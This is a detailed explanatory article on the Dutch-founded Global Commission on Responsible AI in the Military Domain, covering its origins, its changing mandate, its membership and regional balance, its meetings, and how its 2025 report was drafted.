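# The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain: founding, mandate and membership

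## How the Dutch government founded the Commission and what it asked of it

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) was a body of independent experts that advised states, armed forces and companies on how to develop, use and govern military artificial intelligence (AI). The Dutch government announced it in February 2023, and its members first met in July 2024. It closed in September 2025 with its main product, the report *Responsible by Design* (2025). The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, ran its secretariat.

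Much of the public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces also use AI for many other purposes. GC REAIM divided the uses into operational activities, which directly support missions, and non-operational ones, the administrative work that makes missions possible. *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the United Nations in 2025, classed warfighting and intelligence work as operational, and logistics and personnel training as administrative. Britain's Strategic Command, for instance, was using Adarga's Vantage, a commercial program, to organise information. An AI system that sifts surveillance footage for a commander is not an autonomous weapon, but a mistake in it can still get the wrong people killed. The Commission knew of no AI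 system in regular use for decisions at the highest level, such as whether to start a war or join an alliance.

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is also the name of a series of summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. HCSS (2026) described them as a platform for governments, industry, academics and civil society. The first two ended in non-binding statements that states could endorse. After the third, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, left open whether there would be a fourth.

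### From a motion on weapons to a summit on AI

The first of the papers that led to the Commission does not mention AI. It is *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019), a motion that eight members put to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, on 24 April 2019. They argued that new technology was producing weapons cheap and easy enough to spread, and potentially deadly enough to count as weapons of mass destruction, and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They asked the government to join like-minded countries in pressing for a treaty or other binding rules on the production, stationing, spread and use of such weapons.

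The government never fully took up the request as the motion framed it. In answers the Tweede Kamer (2019) printed that September, it was reluctant to class new technologies wholesale as weapons of mass destruction, and it thought other states widely shared its caution. Two years later, in the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), a letter to parliament of 11 October, foreign minister Ben Knapen proposed instead to carry out the motion by holding an international conference on military AI. He chose AI because it was disruptive and had many military uses. He wanted a concrete step towards international agreements on "normative frameworks", on the basis of existing law, and binding rules were no longer the stated aim. He also planned to launch an initiative at the conference but did not describe it, and he left the final decision on the conference's goals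 to the next cabinet.

Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, the next cabinet's ministers of foreign affairs and defence, gave details of the plan in the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), dated 8 July. They wanted as many states as possible to agree on a joint agenda. The conference, which they moved from late 2022 to early 2023, would cover AI in military operations, from preparation and decision-making to the use of force. Its three themes would be the technical characteristics of AI, its responsible military use, and the legal and other frameworks that govern it. By the time of the letter, the ministers had begun closer talks with 17 countries about possible political results.

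The July letter promised that the conference would not be a one-off event, but did not mention a commission. The Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) of 26 January, three weeks before the summit, did not mention one either. In it, the ministers reported that South Korea had agreed to co-host and that they were working on "concrete projects" as a follow-up. Officials at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) also did not raise the idea in the short internal note submitting that letter for approval. The idea may have come late, or the ministers may have been saving it for the summit.

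### The summit and its Call to Action

About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries, including 80 government delegations, attended a summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. At the end, the Dutch government announced plans for a "Global Commission on AI". In his closing speech, Hoekstra (2023) called it a commission "that we aim to launch" and invited the audience to think about its structure. "Announced", the word Hoekstra and Ollongren used that June, is more accurate than later descriptions, including the Commission's own, which say the government launched it at the summit.

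The summit's other result was the Call to Action, a statement for governments, companies, research institutes and others to support. Its supporters agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions when using military AI, and they invited states to draw up national strategies. Reuters called the statement modest in a report carried by the South China Morning Post. Human rights experts and academics pointed out that it was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones or the risk of an AI escalating a conflict.

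None of the 25 points in the REAIM Call to Action mentions a commission. The Call only welcomes initiatives on responsible military AI in general terms and supports more research by universities and think tanks. Some press reports, including one on the website WebJosh, nevertheless said that its signatories had agreed to establish the Commission. The mix-up is easy to understand, because the Dutch government announced both in one news item and put Hoekstra's remark that he was delighted "we've been able to reach agreement on this" directly after the paragraph on the Commission.

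The Commission was a Dutch initiative, which other governments were free to help or ignore. This matters for its standing, because if dozens of states, including the United States and China, had agreed to create it, its advice would have gone to governments that had asked for it.

Sources differ on how many states endorsed the Call. On the day itself, Hoekstra and Reuters both said more than 60. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gives 60, though it also misdates the motion behind the summit to 2021. A month later, GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), an analysis on the site of a Geneva security policy centre, gave 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The ministers wrote of "nearly 60" in April, in the parliamentary exchange between Hammelburg, Hoekstra and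 Ollongren (2023), and of "more than 50" in June. GC REAIM gives 58. The Call stayed open to new states and the government kept a current list, so a rise from 57 to 58 would not be surprising. The fall from over 60 is harder to explain. Hoekstra may have been rounding up, or counting states that had promised support but not yet confirmed it. The safer figure to use is 57 or 58.

### The versions of the mandate

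In February 2023, the government asked the Commission to raise awareness, clarify how to define AI in the military domain, determine how it could be "developed, manufactured and deployed responsibly", and set out the conditions for governing it effectively.

By spring the emphasis had moved to regulation. On 21 April officials wrote in an internal memo, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), that the Commission was to give strategic advice on the most effective way to regulate military AI. In the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) of 23 June, the ministers used slightly softer wording, saying the advice would concern "frameworks and regulation". They expected a group of prominent people from several sectors and regions, supported by academic experts. Four months after the announcement,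 they still had to settle the Commission's membership and task in consultation with South Korea. Byung-se Yun, the former South Korean foreign minister who eventually chaired the Commission, said he was asked in early 2024 to lead it.

A third version was circulating while the Commission was still taking shape. It appears in an undated Utrecht University staff notice, *Jessica Dorsey appointed as Expert Advisor for GC REAIM*, and later, in the past tense, on the HCSS page about the Commission. This version drops the reference to regulation and refers to norms and coherence. The Dutch embassy in Seoul used the same language before the summit there, in Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024).

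| Date | Source | What the Commission was to do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Dutch government | Raise awareness; clarify definitions; determine how to develop, make and deploy military AI responsibly; set out conditions for effective governance |
| 21 April 2023 | Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Give strategic advice on the most effective regulation |
| 23 June 2023 | Dutch government | Give strategic advice on frameworks and regulation; exact task still open |
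| Undated, during set-up | Utrecht University | Over an initial two years, promote mutual awareness among the communities working on the subject, and support norm development and policy coherence |
| September 2025 | GC REAIM | Foster mutual awareness; reflect global debates; offer concrete recommendations to states, militaries and industry |

The Commission was originally meant to "determine" and "set out", but its role became to promote, link and support. GC REAIM defined norms broadly as shared understandings of appropriate behaviour, which need not be law. An expert body can contribute to such norms without any state signing anything, but this also makes it hard to establish afterwards whether the body succeeded.

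The Commission's work changed less than its mission statement. According to HCSS, the report had to address what the various communities understand by responsible military AI, what to take into account at each stage of a system's life from design to use, and which governance mechanisms could make responsible practice possible. These topics are close to the February 2023 tasks, which covered definition, responsible development and deployment, and governance in the same order. The main omission was the earlier promise of advice on regulation as such.

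None of these versions gave the Commission power to negotiate for states or to bind them. States already discussed autonomous weapons in a separate forum, the GGE LAWS, a UN group of governmental experts that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. In July 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren had ruled out using the summit to reach decisions on autonomous weapons outside that treaty. In June 2023 they repeated that REAIM was broader than the group's mandate and was not an alternative platform for formal talks or decisions on the subject. The Commission could still study autonomous weapons and make recommendations about them, but it could not become the forum where states agreed on a ban.

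In a parliamentary exchange, the MP Alexander Hammelburg asked why the ministers had not used the summit to get states to commit to banning fully autonomous weapons. They replied that they had chosen a broad approach to put the subject on the political agenda, and that this would contribute to stronger regulation in time. They wanted to ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law and regulate the rest, but to do both within the UN. They wrote that support for negotiating elsewhere was limited and that all the major military powers belonged to the CCW. A treaty without those powers might achieve little.

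This argument is reasonable for autonomous weapons, but it explains less well why the government expected only non-binding results on other military uses of AI, which the GGE LAWS did not cover, when the motion it was carrying out had asked for binding rules. Officials came closest to explaining this in the April memo, where they wrote that binding agreements on either subject make sense only if enough countries support them.

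### HCSS and the cyberspace precedent

The ministers did not explain in their letters why they had dropped regulation from the Commission's task, nor did their successors when they looked back on it in the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). Hoekstra had told the summit that AI was more a matter of risk management than of traditional arms control, which fits the softer mandate, though he did not connect the two. The source of the new wording, however, is obvious.

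The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) worked on rules of behaviour for states and others online. According to HCSS's page *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*, its purpose was to help promote "mutual awareness and understanding" among the communities working on international cybersecurity and, by linking their dialogues, to contribute to the "essential global task" of supporting coherence in policy and norms. GC REAIM's mission statement follows this almost phrase for phrase, with military AI in place of cyberspace, and was evidently adapted from it. The move from regulation to awareness and coherence may therefore come partly from reusing the older text, and not necessarily from a decision in The Hague or Seoul to ask for less.

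HCSS linked the two bodies. *Launch of Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace* (2017), a GCSC press release from Munich, reports that the Dutch government announced the cyberspace commission together with HCSS and the EastWest Institute, an American think tank. The two think tanks supplied its directors and ran its secretariat. A separate research group supported the commissioners with studies, much as GC REAIM later had an Expert Advisory Group beside its Commissioners. According to Digital Watch's *Advancing cyberstability* (2019), an account of a session on the GCSC's final report, the cyberspace commission, like GC REAIM, was inspired by a series of international conferences, in its case the London process, and its founders hoped to bring outside experts into a state-led dialogue.

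HCSS counted itself among the initiators of the cyberspace commission, but says it became involved in GC REAIM at the request of the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The cyberspace commission also had more backers, including Microsoft, the Internet Society and the governments of France and Singapore. GC REAIM's public acknowledgements centre on the Dutch government, though the British Foreign Office also supported the Commission's work and its policy notes. Although the parallels between the two commissions are strong, the ministers never named the cyberspace commission as a model in their letters on REAIM.

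HCSS had also been involved in the REAIM process. In September 2022, the ministry launched the first summit from UN headquarters in New York with an online talk show, in which HCSS's research director, Tim Sweijs, took part. According to HCSS, he spoke about the need to regulate AI in war through international norms and put a question to a panel that included Hoekstra. The think tank also publicised a session on "algorithmic warfare" at the summit. Sweijs later became the Commission's scientific advisor. This record and the experience of the cyberspace commission made HCSS a natural choice for the ministry.

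It is not known whether the ministry considered anyone else. HCSS is a private think tank, founded in 2007, that does contract research for ministries of defence and foreign affairs, companies and campaign groups, so one would expect a contract or grant agreement. No such agreement, terms of reference or budget for the Commission appears to be public. The ministers mentioned no sum in their letters to parliament, and HCSS gives none on its page about the Commission, though the ministry's yearly budget papers may contain a payment. Without the terms of reference, there is no way to check how much say the ministry kept over the work of a body it described as independent.

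## Who sat on the Commission

Readers have no terms of reference to consult, so they have to judge how independent and how global the Commission was from its membership. GC REAIM's report, *Responsible by Design*, lists a Chair, 17 Commissioners and 31 members of an Expert Advisory Group. Only the Chair and Commissioners were responsible for the report's views, recommendations and conclusions. The experts advised them and wrote policy notes, but GC REAIM said the report did not necessarily reflect the views of the experts or their organisations.

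Employers did not always distinguish between the tiers. Utrecht University announced the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey as a member of the Commission, though she was in the advisory group. She was one of three experts who commented on the text throughout the drafting, but her name in the report is not evidence that she agreed with its recommendations.

### The Chair

Byung-se Yun was South Korea's foreign minister from March 2013 to June 2017, the longest-serving since 1981. According to HCSS, he was a diplomat for 37 years, was posted to the UN in New York and Geneva, and also served as deputy national security adviser. He trained in law and international relations, and he approached AI as a problem of diplomacy between great powers. In a Korea Times article that HCSS republished, he started from Henry Kissinger's late writing on AI arms control and called the wars in Ukraine and Gaza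 "only a small prelude" to AI-enabled machine war. He described the Commission as an independent "track 2" body, the diplomats' term for talks among people who do not represent governments. He expected it to recommend a final international governance framework by the end of 2025, which went further than anything promised in its mission statement.

Yun signed that article as co-chair, and HCSS used the same title in its headline of 10 October 2024. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands’ Global Commission on Responsible AI* (2024), published the month before, also calls him co-chair, as does *Yun Byung-se*, a profile on the website of the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. None of these sources names a second co-chair. HCSS's page of members used both titles, "Co-Chair" on a world map and "Chair" in the list below it. By April 2025, Edinburgh Law School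 (2025) was describing Yun as chair, and the final report also lists him as "Chair". The founders may have planned a second post, perhaps to match the shared Dutch and South Korean hosting of the first summits, and never filled it.

### The Commissioners by field

Computer scientists and engineers were the largest group, with six of the 17 Commissioners. Stuart Russell of the University of California co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Toby Walsh was at the AI institute of the University of New South Wales, and Balaraman Ravindran was at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, including its centre for responsible AI. Mary Cummings of George Mason University, a former US Navy pilot, studied how people and autonomous machines work together. Yi Zeng led a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, according to HCSS, had founded a network on defence AI and arms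 control. Bruce Watson, a self-described "AI optimist" according to HCSS, advised Canada's National Security Centre of Excellence on technology. He worked on explainable AI, which aims to show people why a system produced a given result.

Four Commissioners were lawyers. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame specialised in the law on the use of force. Nehal Bhuta of the University of Edinburgh was included for his knowledge of how humanitarian, criminal and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. Thompson Chengeta taught at Liverpool John Moores University, and Jimena Viveros ran the company IQuilibriumAI.

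Three others studied international politics and war. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania had written about how new forms of military power spread between states. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had written *I, Warbot*, which, according to HCSS, considered the prospects for "creative artificial strategists". Denise Garcia was a professor at Northeastern University in Boston. The Delft philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven was the only specialist in ethics. Saeed Aldhaheri came from a centre for futures studies at the University of Dubai.

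The last two were officials. Brigadier General Pak Shun Ng, a former air force commander, was in charge of policy and strategy at Singapore's defence ministry, and HCSS notes that his portfolio included autonomous weapons. Patricia Adusei-Poku, whose expertise was in privacy rather than weapons, headed Ghana's Data Protection Commission. According to HCSS, she had earlier run data protection for the London 2012 Olympics.

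Like the Commission, the Expert Advisory Group had a core of academics, but more of its members had military backgrounds. HCSS (2024) describes Roy Lindelauf as a former Apache helicopter pilot who led data science at the Dutch defence ministry, and Mun-eon Park as a retired South Korean colonel and military lawyer who had written his doctorate on autonomous weapons. Boris Saavedra, a retired Venezuelan air force general, taught at a US defence university, and Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth was still serving in the Australian Army. Other experts specialised in narrower subjects in which the Commissioners largely lacked expertise, such as James Johnson on AI and nuclear strategy and Zena Assaad on the safety of human-machine teams.

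### How the makeup compares with the promise

In their letter of June 2023, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the Dutch ministers said they would draw on politics, policy, academia, business and civil society for the Commission. An academic group would support it.

Academics also filled most of the main tier. Thirteen of the 17 Commissioners worked mainly at universities or, in Zeng's case, at a national academy of sciences. Three came from government: Ng, Adusei-Poku and, loosely speaking, Watson, who also advised the Canadian government on AI. HCSS listed only Viveros under a company and no Commissioner under a charity or campaign group, although some of the professors campaigned in their own time. Yun was the only former minister.

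Job titles understate some commissioners' government experience. Horowitz, counted as an academic, had just spent more than two years at the US Department of Defense. The number of commissioners in official posts also fell over time. On 1 August 2025, the month before the report came out, TechAfrica News (2025) identified Arnold Kavaarpuo as acting head of Ghana's data protection regulator, and by November GhanaWeb's *Patricia Adusei-Poku urges stronger commitment to data governance implementation* (2025) was calling Adusei-Poku its former director. Ng has since retired from the armed forces, according to *Ng Pak Shun*, a profile from Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, where he is now a fellow.

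The affiliations that HCSS published for the two tiers include no large AI developer or arms manufacturer. This protected the Commission from a conflict of interest, since such firms would have been advising on rules for their own products. But the Commission addressed part of its advice to industry, and no Commissioner knew from a current job what a major developer would accept or what its newest systems could do.

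The Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), a ministerial letter of that December, called the Commissioners and experts independent. This is easy to accept for the professors but harder for serving officers. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described Hepworth's appointment as a chance for the Army "to have a seat at the table" in global AI governance, and quoted a brigadier as saying that the Army had to expand its use of AI or be at a marked disadvantage. Hepworth may well have spoken his own mind in meetings, but his employer plainly saw the place as partly its own. Ng was in a similar position one tier up, where members did share responsibility for the text. His membership meant that the Commission was not quite the "track 2" body Yun described.

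### Two counts by region

The ministers had also promised members from different regions, and in their foreword to the report their successors named the mix of expertise and regional perspectives as its strength. HCSS illustrated the regional mix with a world map that placed each member in a region, but it did not state its criteria. For example, the map places Garcia under Latin America, though she worked in Boston. The table counts the 17 Commissioners by their region on that map and then by the country of the institution HCSS listed for each. Payne's institution is taken from his separate HCSS profile.

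| Region | HCSS map | Listed institution |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 4 | 6 |
| Europe | 3 | 4 |
| Africa | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America, including Central America | 2 | 0 |
| Asia | 3 | 3 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 | 1 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 |
| No country given | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

Four people account for all the differences. Counting by workplace moves Garcia to the United States, Chengeta from Africa to Britain, and Watson from Africa to Canada. Viveros, whom HCSS mapped to Central America, drops out because HCSS gave no country for her company. The combined total for North America and Europe rises from seven of the 17 Commissioners to ten, five of whom worked at American universities. Only Adusei-Poku remains in Africa, though Watson could count there too because he also co-directed research at an African cybersecurity centre. Adding Yun would raise Asia to four on either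 count.

The difference between mapped region and place of work is just as large among the experts. HCSS mapped five of them to Latin America but listed only two, Edson Prestes in Brazil and Nayat Sánchez-Pi in Chile, at institutions there. The only expert it mapped to the Middle East and North Africa, Mohammed Soliman, worked at a think tank in the United States.

Neither method is clearly right. The ministers had promised knowledge and experience from different regions, and a scholar still has these after taking a job in Boston or Liverpool. But an employer's country affects which officials someone meets and which armed forces they know at first hand. The institutional count can also mislead. HCSS listed the Chilean lawyer Marcos López Oneto under a centre in Washington, though he taught in Santiago and Buenos Aires. The map does not record origin consistently either, since it places Saeedeh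 Babaii, who took her degrees in Iran and then worked in Germany, under North America. Overall, the members' backgrounds seem to have been more varied than their workplaces.

Among the main military powers, the United States, China, India and Britain had a Commissioner at one of their institutions. China also had two experts, the law professors Fan Yang and Li Qiang. France and Japan had one expert each and no Commissioner. HCSS listed nobody in either tier at an institution in Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey or Germany, so the countries fighting the wars that Yun had called a prelude were missing, though one of the experts, Ingvild Bode, studied Russian practice from Denmark. Russia had not endorsed the Call to Action either, and a Russian member might have maintained contact with it. Contact would have been the main benefit, because members sat as individuals and could not commit their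 countries, as with Zeng and China.

### Differences between the lists

The final report lists 17 Commissioners and 31 experts, but the web list, which HCSS retitled "former members" after the Commission closed, has only 16 and 29. The web list omits Payne and the experts Babaii and Li Qiang. Payne was certainly a Commissioner, since HCSS gave him a profile under that title and listed him as a Commissioner at three sessions in its account of the September 2024 Seoul summit. His omission looks like an editing mistake, and the two experts were probably left out by mistake too.

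Marietje Schaake, by contrast, is on the HCSS map as a Commissioner for Europe but not in the web list or the report. Brookings' *Marietje Schaake* describes her as a policy director at Stanford University and a former member of the European Parliament, so she would have been the Commission's only elected politician. HCSS did not keep the map up to date. It still marks the Abu Dhabi meeting of May 2025 as "TBD", and Schaake's name is most likely left over from an early line-up. It is unclear whether she resigned or never took up the seat.

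The totals grew in the first year. Edinburgh Law School wrote of "around fifteen" members in September 2024 and 18 Commissioners in April 2025. The second figure may include Schaake, or may be the final 17 plus Yun. Horowitz probably joined late. In his CV, Horowitz (2024) lists himself at the Defense Department until August 2024, a month after the Commission first met, and HCSS did not include him among the 14 Commissioners it named at the Seoul summit. HCSS did not name Aldhaheri or Ravindran there either, but they may not have travelled. Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney seems to have been the last expert to join. HCSS had biographies of the other 30 experts in December 2024, and Edinburgh counted 31 experts the following April.

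### How members were chosen

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs invited Bhuta directly, according to Edinburgh Law School. O'Connell (2024) also places the Commission under the ministry in her CV. She dates her membership from 2023, before Yun became Chair, so either the ministry approached her early or she counted from the announcement. Hepworth was "approached", according to his employer, which attributes his selection to his practical military experience with AI and his doctorate in computer science. Utrecht attributes Dorsey's selection to her knowledge of humanitarian law and AI.

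All this suggests that members were selected by invitation, apparently with no open call or published criteria. South Korea was to have a say in the Commission's composition, but how much influence it had beyond the choice of Yun is not on record.

Several of those invited already had ties to the summits or to HCSS. Payne had given a plenary address in The Hague in 2023, and Dorsey had coordinated a session there. Van den Hoven's university had worked with the summit's academic forum, and the expert Matthijs Maas had worked at HCSS. Others knew each other from earlier panels. Zeng and the experts Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Maria Vanina Martinez all sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Zeng, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Prestes and Catherine Tessier had all worked on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, but it means the Commission drew heavily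 on people whom governments were already consulting.

### Members' views on autonomous weapons

The members did not share a position on whether to ban autonomous weapons, the most disputed question in the field. Russell was working to ban lethal ones. He argues that they are weapons of mass destruction because, with no need for human operators, a few people can launch a very large number of them at once. Walsh helped to organise a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They warned of an arms race that would make such weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs.

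O'Connell argued from law. HCSS lists her 2023 article "Banning Autonomous Weapons: A Legal and Ethical Mandate". Calling a ban a mandate is a stronger claim than calling it wise, because it means governments are not free to trade the ban off against military advantage.

Horowitz came from the other side of the argument. According to Doha Forum's *Prof. Michael C. Horowitz*, he had directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023, while he worked there. The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many new systems. One argument for this approach is that autonomy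 comes in degrees and some missile defences already have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, so a broadly worded ban would cover weapons that protect people. Because officials carry out their government's policy, the directive is only indirect evidence of what Horowitz himself believed.

Bhuta does not fit neatly into either camp. When he joined, he said that the existing rules on force, the conduct of hostilities and human rights would be "indispensable frameworks" for the use of military AI, but acknowledged that the technology might pose new challenges to the law itself.

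HCSS printed one statement from the advisory group word for word under three names, Michael Raska, Ruttkamp-Bloem and Prestes, presumably by a copying error, so it cannot safely be attributed to any of them. Its writer, a self-declared pacifist, would always argue for a total ban on autonomous weapons or on any military AI, but thought a ban unlikely in current politics and wanted to help create safeguards instead. Hepworth, by contrast, wanted practical solutions that would let armed forces "employ these technologies responsibly".

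Supporters of a ban and a former Pentagon official therefore had to share responsibility for one text. Horowitz sat on the five-member committee that drafted it. Russell, Walsh and O'Connell were not on the committee, though Russell and O'Connell helped run the workstreams that contributed to the text.

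## How the Commission did its work

The Commissioners had about a year of meetings to agree on that text. They met in person five times, first in Washington in July 2024 and last in The Hague in June 2025. No minutes appear to be public. HCSS's short notices of the meetings, the experts' policy notes, the report's acknowledgements and a paper the Commission sent to the UN show most of the steps from discussion to text, but little of the debate among the Commissioners.

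### Five meetings and a workshop

HCSS's *GC REAIM Meeting Washington DC* (2024) dates the first meeting to 8 and 9 July, around that year's NATO summit. The Commission's partner for the meeting was the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. On 10 July the Commissioners and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a symposium for outside experts, where the Commissioners shared their "preliminary conclusions". These were probably little more than an agenda, since the Commissioners had worked together for only two days. At later stops, the Commission again held a members' meeting and a symposium with local guests.

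The second meeting took place in Seoul on 11 September 2024, the day after the REAIM summit there. According to HCSS's *Second GC REAIM Meeting Seoul, South Korea* (2024), members reviewed the summit and set directions for the Commission's working groups, called workstreams. The Seoul International Law Academy supported the event. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* lists Yun, the Commission's Chair, as the academy's chairman. At the summit itself, the Commission organised three sessions, and Commissioners led the table discussions at a working lunch for heads of delegation, as HCSS (2024) reported. The Commission later said it had contributed to the summit's Blueprint for Action, but did not specify which parts.

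The members met in Stellenbosch from 12 to 14 November 2024 to bring the workstreams together and plan the following year's work. A defence AI research unit at the university's military science faculty hosted them. *Shaping Responsible Military AI* (Dalton, 2024) describes a symposium session that gave them some local evidence on how the South African armed forces used AI and who benefits from investment in it. HCSS's *Third GC REAIM Meeting Stellenbosch, South Africa* (2024) states that the Commission's "perceived legitimacy" had risen significantly since the first two meetings. This was the organiser's own opinion, and the only evidence it offered was the work on the Blueprint.

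The advisory group met separately in Edinburgh for two days in March 2025. More than 20 experts discussed drafts of their policy notes, with observers from the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Edinburgh Law School convened the workshop with support from the British Foreign Office (Edinburgh Law School, 2025). One of the main topics was automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement.

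The last two Commission meetings dealt with the report. According to HCSS's *Fourth GC REAIM Meeting Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates* (2025), members worked on the draft in Abu Dhabi from 6 to 8 May 2025, hosted by TRENDS Research & Advisory, a local think tank, and again with British support. They met for the last time at HCSS's offices on 24 and 25 June, during the NATO summit in The Hague. HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague* says the secretariat was already "finalising" the report by then, so there was probably little room for large changes.

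The Commission met in five regions, but never in Latin America, South Asia or Oceania. Two of the meetings coincided with NATO summits, which made it convenient to reach officials, but the summits were an odd setting for a body that aimed to be global.

Sources differ on how long the work took. HCSS gives an initial term of two years, and its notice of the final meeting also refers to "the past two years", although the first meeting had been less than twelve months earlier. Edinburgh Law School dates the Commission's creation to March 2024, 18 months before the report was published in September 2025. In his foreword, Yun wrote of "sixteen months" of deliberations. Sixteen months from March 2024 ends in July 2025, when the last round of comments began. The figures are consistent if two years was the planned term, 18 months was the time from set-up to publication, and 16 months was the period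 Yun counted as deliberation. None of these figures counts from the Dutch announcement in February 2023.

The Commission had a deadline of September 2025 because Spain had planned to hold the third summit that month. The summit was postponed to the following year, but the Commission kept to its deadline.

### From discussion to text

GC REAIM names eight Commissioners who ran the workstreams as facilitators or co-facilitators: Bhuta, Chengeta, Garcia, O'Connell, Russell, Van den Hoven, Viveros and Watson. The acknowledgements do not list what each workstream covered. This is a guess, but pairs of Commissioners may have run four workstreams, one for each main part of the Commission's UN paper (technology, peace and security, decision-making, and governance).

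A Drafting Committee of Chengeta, Garcia, Horowitz, Van den Hoven and Viveros then shaped the report's structure and content. All but Horowitz had also run workstreams. None of the computer scientists and engineers sat on the committee, but their knowledge reached the text through Russell and Watson in the workstreams and through the experts. Zena Assaad, Ariel Conn and Dorsey reviewed the text and advised on technical points throughout the drafting.

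Three HCSS employees made up the secretariat. Michel Rademaker headed it, and Sweijs was scientific advisor. Sofia Romansky coordinated the project and was its penholder, the person who keeps the master copy of a shared text and writes in what the others agree. A penholder often has to choose the wording when comments conflict, which gave Romansky some influence, although the Commissioners are responsible for the result. She and Sweijs also took part in the Commission's events, and each moderated a panel in Stellenbosch. Dalton mistakenly wrote that the Dutch government had appointed HCSS "as the Global Commission", an understandable error for someone who had watched the secretariat at work.

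A footnote in the report gives one glimpse of how members' opinions became text. It accompanies a table that rates twelve military uses of AI as low, moderate or high on four criteria:

- how far the use differs from civilian ones
- how much it involves systems whose failure could cause serious harm
- how far it depends on machine learning
- how easily a fault could spread to other activities

According to the footnote, the ratings are based on "collective GC REAIM inputs" from the meetings and the drafting process. Military medicine rates high for possible harm, but the Commission gave it lower priority because it overlaps with civilian practice. Command and control rates high on all four criteria and became a priority. Readers cannot tell whether any member disputed a rating.

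### Two rounds of outside comment

The Commission asked outsiders for comments twice. It called the first round, in February and March 2025, a red teaming exercise, which means asking people to attack a plan to find its weak points. Members were still drafting in Abu Dhabi two months later, so the critics can only have seen an early version or an outline. The second round, in July and August 2025, was a silent procedure, in which a draft stands unless someone objects before a deadline.

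The report lists the commenters from both rounds together, so it is unclear who saw which version. Ten ministries from six countries took part. The three summit hosts (the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain) and the United Kingdom each commented through their foreign and defence ministries, while Singapore and Kenya commented only through their defence ministries.

The list also names ten individuals. Five worked for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington. One each came from the ICRC, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups. Rosanna Fanni and Heidy Khlaaf are listed without an affiliation.

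Some of these outsiders had colleagues inside the Commission. Ng worked at Singapore's defence ministry, and the experts Vincent Boulanin and Marcos López Oneto had posts at SIPRI and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The list includes no ministry from the United States, China, India or France, and no AI developer or arms manufacturer. The investment fund was the closest to an industry representative, although the report includes a separate set of recommendations for industry.

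### The experts' policy notes

The experts' main written contribution was a series of short papers with policy recommendations, 19 by the Commission's count. The experts had discussed 20 drafts in Edinburgh, so one was presumably dropped or merged into another. Outsiders also contributed. Herwin Meerveld, who was in neither tier, co-wrote one paper with Lindelauf, and Keketso Kgomosotho and Adebayo Okeowo are thanked in the report for contributing to the series.

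HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert Policy Note Series* summarises the first six policy notes. James Johnson, for example, examined how AI could raise the risk of escalation between nuclear powers, and Boulanin examined how generative AI in weapons could cause accidents or weaken human control. Seumas Miller argued that people, not AI systems, must remain accountable for what autonomous weapons do.

Several notes visibly influenced the report. Meerveld and Lindelauf's *Context Is Everything* sorts military AI into 75 contexts, each with its own requirements. GC REAIM cites it repeatedly and shares its premise that the uses of AI depend at least on the domain (for instance, land or cyberspace), the type of activity, and the point on the scale between peace and full-scale war. On this view, a general verdict on "military AI" would be of little use.

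Edson Prestes, Nayat Sánchez-Pi and Maria Vanina Martinez called for clear definitions and structured taxonomies. The Commission built such a taxonomy and, in its UN paper, warned against new terms that people might use to "circumvent or obscure existing legal obligations". For example, a ministry that relabels part of a weapon as a decision aid may be tempted to skip the legal review a weapon requires.

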